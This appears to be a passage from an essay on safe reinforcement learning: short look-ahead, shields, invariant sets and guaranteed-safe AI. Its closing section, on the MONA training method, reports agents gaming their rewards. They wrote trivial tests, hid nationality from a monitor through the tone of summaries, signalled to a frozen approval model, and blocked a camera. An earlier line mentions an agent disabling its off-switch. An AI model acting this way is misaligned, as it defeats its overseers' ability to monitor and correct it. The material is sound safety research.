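A short horizon can be enough if the designer knows how quickly damage follows once it is unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. If the car is too fast and too close, it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. To avoid that position, the agent never has to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and slows by 5 metres per second every second stops in four seconds, which is 40 steps at ten decisions per second.

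In their method, the designer supplies a list of unsafe states, such as collisions. They call a state irrecoverable if it isn't unsafe itself but every sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state. Their central assumption is that every irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one within a fixed number of steps, $H^*$, whatever the agent does. This assumption excludes an unstoppable 30-bit timer unless $H^*$ is over a billion.

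The agent's reward is changed so that an unsafe state lasts forever and costs $C$ at every step. Let $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and then costs $C$ forever, for a total of at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*})-C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}$$

A safe action leaves the agent able to avoid unsafe states forever, which is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is always better if

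$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

An agent that plans perfectly with this reward therefore never enters an unsafe state if it starts from a safe one. The factor $\gamma^{H^*}$ is the same discounting that made late losses vanish from the impact penalty. Here the designer can compensate for it, because the delay has a known limit. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.99, the value that Thomas and colleagues used, $C$ has to exceed these amounts:

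| Longest delay $H^*$ | Cost per step $C$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 |
| 10,000 | about 4 × 10⁴³ |

A designer can't raise the weight of an impact penalty in the same way, because an agent with a very high $\lambda$ does nothing. In the method of Thomas and colleagues, a perfect planner never incurs the cost $C$, however large it is. In their experiments, though, raising $C$ reduced the agent's accidents but slowed its learning of the task.

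The assumption limits only the time between the point of no return and the damage. Even if a vase travels along a belt for a million steps, the agent needs to look ahead only far enough to take it off before the end. This agent is penalized when the vase breaks, so it has a reason to remove it, unlike an agent with a stepwise impact penalty. But someone must have listed "broken vase" as an unsafe state, and impact penalties were supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

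Thomas and colleagues also prove a version for an agent with a learned model. The model predicts a set of possible next states for each action, and the proof assumes that the true next state is always in the set. The agent values each action by the worst state in that action's set. If some action is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ by this estimate, the action the agent chooses is safe. In unfamiliar situations, the sets may be so large that no action reaches this threshold.

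The proof assumes the worst case, but this made the agent too cautious to explore, so the practical algorithm averages over several models instead. It looked ten steps ahead, which worked slightly better than five. Thomas and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots, where an accident meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. Its rewards were similar to or better than those of methods without a model, and it had far fewer accidents. These accidents follow quickly from a loss of balance, so the tests fit the assumption but provide little evidence about slow damage. Thomas and colleagues note that the rollout should be longer than $H^*$, which the designer doesn't know in practice, and that lengthening it gives the model's errors more time to build up.

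The paper's appendix sketches an extension to worlds where actions have random outcomes. It counts an action as irrecoverable if the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at least $p$ even with the best later choices, and assumes that such an action leads to an unsafe state within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. The derivation then divides by $q\gamma^H-p$, which must be positive for the result to hold. But the appendix also states that $q$ can't be larger than $p$, which makes the divisor negative for any $\gamma$ below 1, so no cost $C$ is large enough.

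The approach could still work if there were a clear gap between safe actions, with a risk well below $p$, and doomed ones, which fail within $H$ steps with a probability well above $p$. The loose shelf doesn't meet this condition, because a vase that the agent can't take down again is certain to break eventually but has only a 0.1% chance of breaking within 1,000 steps.

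## What kind of check could replace a longer horizon?

A rollout of any fixed length can end just before the damage occurs. Engineers who build robots and control systems have the same problem, and they usually handle it by running a short simulation and requiring its final state to meet a condition. If that state belongs to a set that the system never leaves, and every state in the set is acceptable, they don't need to simulate any further.

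### Why the end state matters

A plan can avoid collisions and still end in an irrecoverable state, like the car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, calculates when this happens to a robot on a straight track. A robot moving at speed $v$ that can slow down at a rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop in front of a wall. If an object is coming towards it at speed $v_b$, the robot has to brake and then reverse until it moves as fast as the object, so it needs a distance of $(v+v_b)^2/2a$.

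For a robot that is moving at 2 metres per second and can slow by 1 metre per second every second, these distances are 2 metres for a wall and 8 metres for an object approaching at the robot's own speed. If the object is only 7 metres away, they collide after about 2.6 seconds even if the robot brakes at once. A planner that looks two seconds ahead does not detect this collision. A paper co-written by Althoff, a roboticist at the Technical University of Munich, therefore requires the vehicle to be in a set of safe states at the end of its planning horizon.

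The natural candidate is an invariant set, which already appeared in the busy beaver proofs. Here it means a set of states that the system never leaves under a stated policy. If a robot's policy is to stand still, the states in which it is upright and at rest form such a set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses invariant sets to build a shield, a filter that overrides a learned agent's unsafe actions. The designer supplies a backup policy, such as one that stops a running robot and keeps it upright. A state is recoverable if the backup policy leads from it into the invariant set within $N$ steps without passing through an unsafe state. Before each action, the shield simulates that action followed by the backup policy. If the action leads to a recoverable state, the robot takes it. Otherwise, the robot follows the backup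 policy for that step.

To prove that this keeps the robot safe, we only need to consider one step. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield allows the proposed action, the next state is recoverable because the shield has just tested it. If the backup policy takes over, the next state is also recoverable because it lies on the path that made the current state recoverable. Since the robot starts in a recoverable state, it follows by induction that it stays in one, however long it runs.

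Model predictive control relies on the same argument. The controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again, so it could eventually have no acceptable plan left. A controller is recursively feasible if having an acceptable plan now guarantees having one at the next step. Designers can ensure this by making every plan end in an invariant set. At the next step, the controller can then reuse the rest of its old plan and add a step that stays inside the set.

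The largest set that could serve this purpose is the viability kernel. It contains every state from which at least one way of acting keeps the system in acceptable states forever. In the example of a vase on a conveyor belt, the system leaves the kernel as soon as no action can save the vase, even though the vase is still whole.

### Options that last

An impact penalty can borrow this condition. As before, $I(s)$ is the state after one no-op. The designer chooses the goals that should stay attainable, sets a minimum attainable utility $c_i$ for each, and looks for a set $E$ such that

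$$s\in E\;\Rightarrow\; I(s)\in E\quad\text{and}\quad V^*_{R_i}(s)\ge c_i\ \text{ for every goal } i$$

The agent may take an action only if a short inaction rollout ends in $E$. By induction, every goal then stays attainable for as long as the agent does nothing. (Attainable utility has to stay above the minimum during the rollout as well, or a temporary loss could slip through.)

Suppose the vase breaks at step 5, as before, and the minimum value is 250. In a two-step rollout, the agent puts the vase on the belt and waits once. The vase is still whole at the end, so a plain two-step comparison gives a penalty of 0. But no-ops lead from this state to a broken vase, so any set $E$ that contains this state and that no-ops never leave must also contain the broken vase. The broken vase has a value of 0, which is below the minimum, so no such $E$ is allowed and the agent may not put the vase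 on the belt.

The condition can be checked without simulating the fall. The designer can describe a set of states in simple terms, such as "the vase is on the table, and no timer that could tip it off is running". Someone then proves once that a no-op from any state in the set leads to another state in the set. After that, the agent only has to test whether its rollout ends in the set. The test takes the same time for a 10-bit timer as for a 64-bit one.

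| What the agent does | What follows if it then waits | Penalty from a 50-step rollout | Two-step rollout with end condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the vase along the table | Nothing | 0 | Pass |
| Puts the vase on the belt | It breaks at step 5 | 250 | Fail |
| Starts a 30-bit timer that tips the vase off | It breaks after a billion steps | 0 | Fail |
| Puts the vase on a belt to a padded tray | It reaches the tray at step 5, whole | 0 | Fail |

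The last row is a mistake, because the tray is harmless. If the designer adds "the vase is on the tray" to the description, a five-step rollout passes this action, but a two-step rollout still fails it. So a rollout that is too short forbids safe actions if it has an end condition, and allows harmful ones if it doesn't. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) likewise states that the number of simulated steps affects its shield's computing time and caution but not the safety proof. Bastani's shield can even stop checking when it runs out of time and treat the state as not recoverable.

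### Two futures instead of one

The condition fails as soon as something changes without the agent. If one of the goals is for the sushi to stay uneaten, even doing nothing fails the test, because the customer then eats it. An agent that takes the dish off the belt would pass, but that is again interference.

The condition therefore has to cover pairs of states: $x$, the state after the agent's action and some waiting, and $y$, the state after waiting alone. Instead of $E$, the designer needs a set of pairs $P$ such that

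$$(x,y)\in P\;\Rightarrow\;(I(x),I(y))\in P\quad\text{and}\quad V^*_{R_i}(y)-V^*_{R_i}(x)\le\delta\ \text{ for every } i$$

where $\delta$ is a small tolerance for ordinary moves. If the two rollouts end in a pair that belongs to $P$, the action never costs more than $\delta$ of any goal, compared with inaction, however long the agent waits.

Doing nothing now always passes the check, because two identical states stay identical. Stepping aside also passes, because the two states differ only in where the agent stands, and the customer eats the dish in both. If the agent puts the vase on the belt, the first state leads to a broken vase and the second to a whole one, so no set $P$ contains the pair and the action fails.

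A set of pairs also avoids the long search that can be needed when both futures loop. If the vase is out of danger throughout both loops, one proof about a single no-op is enough.

The formula above counts only losses, so it would let the agent disable its off-switch. The end condition sets how far ahead the comparison reaches, but not which differences should count.

In formal verification, a hyperproperty is a property that compares several runs of a system. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a safety specification can express hyperproperties and questions about what would otherwise have happened, which a reward function typically can't. The comparison with inaction is one example. The shields in the experiments below use an absolute list of unsafe states instead, so the experiments test the look-ahead but not the comparison.

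### Making the agent carry out the rescue

If the check considers only no-ops after an action, it is too strict for many ordinary tasks. An agent on its way to the store could never open the front door, because the wind would knock over the vase if the agent then did nothing. A backup policy would solve this. If the policy is to close the door and then stand still, opening the door leads to a recoverable state, so the shield allows it.

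A shield forces the agent to carry out a possible rescue, whereas attainable utility only assumed that it would. When the agent is outside and tries to walk on, the shield detects that the door could then no longer be closed in time, so the backup policy closes it first. Similarly, the agent could put the vase on the belt and leave it there until step 4, when the backup policy would take it off.

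For this to work, the shield needs the initial inaction baseline, which is hard to track over long periods. A stepwise baseline would already include the vase on the belt, and an absolute rule would make the shield rescue other people's vases too. The rescue also fails if someone switches the agent off at step 2, whereas the stricter check with no-ops would have kept the vase off the belt.

### How far look-ahead gets without an end condition

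The clearest measurements of look-ahead alone come from Atari games. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, such as not letting a gun overheat or not losing a life. They took agents trained with five well-known methods and ran them from 30 starting conditions. Every agent violated 24 of the properties, and only four were satisfied by all agents.

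The shield searches the possible action sequences for the next $H$ steps and blocks an action if none of its continuations stays safe for that long. It puts no further condition on the final state. With $H$ at 5, two of the agents satisfied all the properties whose violations always have a cause at most ten frames back. But for one of these agents, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run with or without the shield, and for the other, 21 did. In the bowling game, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins. Searching that far ahead is infeasible because an Atari game has up to 18 actions per step. Five steps already allow 1.9 million sequences, and 100 steps allow more than $10^{125}$. The shield usually finds a safe sequence long before it has tried them all, but the computation it needs still grows exponentially with $H$.

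Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, varied how many steps ahead their shield checks. The shield is given the possible transitions and learns their probabilities during training. It normally allows an action if some way of continuing gives at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next $h$ steps. In the Crossroads world, the agent chooses once between two roads and then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but can end in an unsafe state. In Gravity, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can drag it in. The figures are averages over 100 training runs.

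| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In Crossroads, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe both with a shield that looks 75 steps ahead and with no shield. Most of the danger must lie near the end of the road, because a steady risk that added up to 40% over 100 steps would have exceeded the 5% limit within about ten steps. In Gravity, looking further ahead keeps making the agent safer, but at 200 steps the agent loses nearly all its reward. The shield also doesn't track the risks the agent has already taken, so the agent can take another small risk at every step.

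A system can have a good record in practice even if its check is flawed. Fraichard reviewed the collision avoidance of several robot museum tour guides and an automated wheelchair, which had moved through crowds for long periods without noticeable problems. The tour guides' methods treated moving people as stationary, and the wheelchair's method ignored collisions beyond a time limit. He suggested, admitting that this was provocative, that the robots had avoided collisions only because people got out of their way.

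### What shields with an end condition achieve

Bastani tested his shield on a cart that has to roll to the right while balancing a pole. The learned policy had trained on runs of 200 steps, and he tested it on runs of 1,000. Its probability of being in a safe state fell to almost zero without the shield but stayed at 100% with it, even though the shield simulated at most 100 steps at a time. A shield without the recovery phase, which had to keep the cart inside the invariant set at all times, was just as safe, but the cart barely moved.

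The backup policy can also interfere with the task. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) let a small planner choose the recovery action, provided every state in its plan was recoverable. The planner looked only five steps ahead, but the guarantee still covered all later time. On eight navigation tasks with moving obstacles, the ordinary shield intervened 124.1 times per episode and the new one 24.7 times. In one version of the hardest task, where the goal lies behind two rotating walls, the ordinary shield kept pushing the agent back out of the first gap. Its average return was −0.9, compared with 13.0 for the new shield.

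Both methods need an exact model of a deterministic environment. Goodall and Belardinelli instead use a model that learns from experience and estimates its own uncertainty, though the designer still supplies the backup policy and its invariant set. By the end of training, their agent was safe in every evaluation run in all ten environments, and in seven it had the highest return of any method that was safe in every run. On one obstacle course, an agent trained only to keep its average number of violations low had a return of 34.2 but was never safe, while theirs had a return of 22.9. Their agent did violate the constraints early in training, before the model had enough data.

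### Finding the set

The result for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is less encouraging. The shield intervened at every step, leaving the backup policy in control. The robot never fell and collected the full reward of 1,000 for staying healthy, but it seems to have learned nothing about hopping. Goodall and Belardinelli blame the backup policy and the small size of the invariant set they could verify. They call finding large enough sets for complex robots an open challenge, and Hopper's state has only 11 measurements. Exact methods for computing such sets take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

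Road traffic is also difficult because inevitable collision states are hard to compute quickly outside a few simple scenarios, according to *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems*. This is true even for a bicycle model of a vehicle's motion in a moderately complex static scene. With moving obstacles, the computation requires knowing their paths for all future time. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* presents an algorithm that approximates the kernel. The paper states that safety can't be ensured forever in general, though it achieves this in two special cases.

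Fraichard and Bouraine settle for a weaker guarantee that if a collision is inevitable, the robot will be at rest when it happens. They call this passive motion safety. It resembles a comparison with inaction because the robot must not run into people but doesn't have to get out of their way.

Preserving options is probably harder than avoiding collisions. A car designer can list the unsafe states and knows that a parked car is usually safe. The designer of a household agent would need to describe everything in the house that could later affect any of the chosen goals. If the description leaves out a timer, the proof that no-ops never lead out of the set is wrong, but if it forbids all timers, the agent can't use the oven.

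Some recent methods learn part of the answer from data:

- *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) trains safety critics, networks that estimate later costs, so that the shield can look further ahead without a longer simulation.
- Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train a critic to estimate the probability that a whole multi-step routine will finish safely. They report considerably safer training than with a step-by-step shield, at equal task performance.
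- *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) builds sets that the agent can stay in with high probability, and sets aside separate data to certify them.

A critic takes less work than a proof, but it must be trained on the kind of damage in question. If no vase broke during training, its estimate for a vase on a conveyor belt is a guess.

### When the model is uncertain

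If the world is random, an invariant set may not exist. Almost any shelf could give way, so a set of states that the vase can never leave would be empty. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore allow a small probability of failure $\epsilon_t$ at each step and bound the total risk by the sum of these probabilities. For Hopper, a probability of 0.0001 per step adds up to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, which guarantees safety with a probability of at least 90%. Over 10,000 steps the sum reaches 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

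The total stays finite if the allowance for each step shrinks quickly enough, for example as $\epsilon/((t+1)^2\pi^2)$. This extends the guarantee to infinite time, but the standard becomes very strict. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the risk at step 1,000 can be only about one in 100 million. The shield would have to intervene more and more often, and the model would have to be accurate enough to tell such small risks apart.

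As with the loose shelf, a designer who knows the exact probabilities doesn't need a horizon. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a gridworld with a slippery cliff, where the shield computes the smallest possible probability of ever reaching the lava. Designers rarely know the exact probabilities, so *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a set of possible transition probabilities and assumes the worst case. It proves that the shield admits exactly the policies that are safe for the whole set. The guarantee holds as long as the true probabilities lie in the set, but a wider set leaves the agent fewer actions.

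### How long would a guaranteed-safe system stay safe?

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed-safe AI sets no fixed time span. It requires the world model to cover *all* future effects of the system that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. They consider tests a poor basis for long-term guarantees because the situations a system meets grow less like the tested ones over time. A powerful AI would speed up this drift by creating new situations itself.

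In their own example of an imperfect model, the specification does have a horizon of $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model then meets it in the real world with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% for 1,000 steps, 37% for a million and 0.005% for ten million. Proof by induction covers all later time in the model, but it can't prevent this decline. Fraichard similarly admits that in his own field, guarantees that no collision ever takes place assumed an accurate model of the future up to the appropriate time horizon.

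One remedy that Dalrymple and colleagues mention is to make the model's limits part of the specification. If a theory is reliable only under certain conditions, the system must also prove that it will never leave those conditions. This requirement is another invariant, and it would stop the decline if the theory were exactly right within its limits.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. An AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate model should be too. This answer is reasonable for damage that an AI plans, but weaker for accidental side effects, since an agent can put a vase on a belt without knowing or caring where the belt leads.

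### Asking an overseer instead

A person who sees the vase on the belt can object without a proof. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this kind of judgement. An ordinary agent learns to maximise the sum of its present and later rewards, whereas a MONA agent learns to maximise only the reward for its current step. That reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still follow long plans, but only as far as the overseer sees why their steps are useful.

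This removes the agent's reason to set something up now for a later reward. Slowing a belt so that the vase falls after the accounting period brings no reward by itself, so the agent learns to do it only if the overseer approves of slowing belts. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that the agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but none to influence later states or rewards.

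The MONA paper tests its method in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program to check against those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs were poor. With MONA and the same rewards, it passed fewer of its own tests but did better on hidden ones. In the second, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on them. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. The ordinary agent hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, where a monitor didn't notice it, and the MONA agent did not. In the third, a gridworld, the ordinary agent blocked a camera so that it could score twice, while the MONA agent scored once as intended. The first two settings have only two steps, so the evidence about long delays comes from the gridworld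 and the proof.

The overseer has to judge the plan rather than its results. In the loan task, the researchers also tried an approval score computed by letting a frozen copy of a model finish the episode. The agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen model, and the cheating came back. An inaction rollout has no second model to signal to, but it also scores actions by simulated results, so an agent could still learn to exploit errors in the simulation.

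MONA does not prevent an agent from cheating within a single step, and the agent still has a reason to make a bad action look good to the overseer. MONA also removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model that has acquired harmful aims in some other way may still pursue them over many steps. Along with harmful plans, the method discards useful ones that no overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring was better.

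Overseer approval relies on the overseer's foresight, rather than a longer horizon, to catch delayed side effects. An overseer who knows the building can approve a conveyor belt that leads to the next stage of production and reject one that ends in mid-air, without having to describe either in advance. But if the overseer has never seen the far end of the belt, they may approve both.
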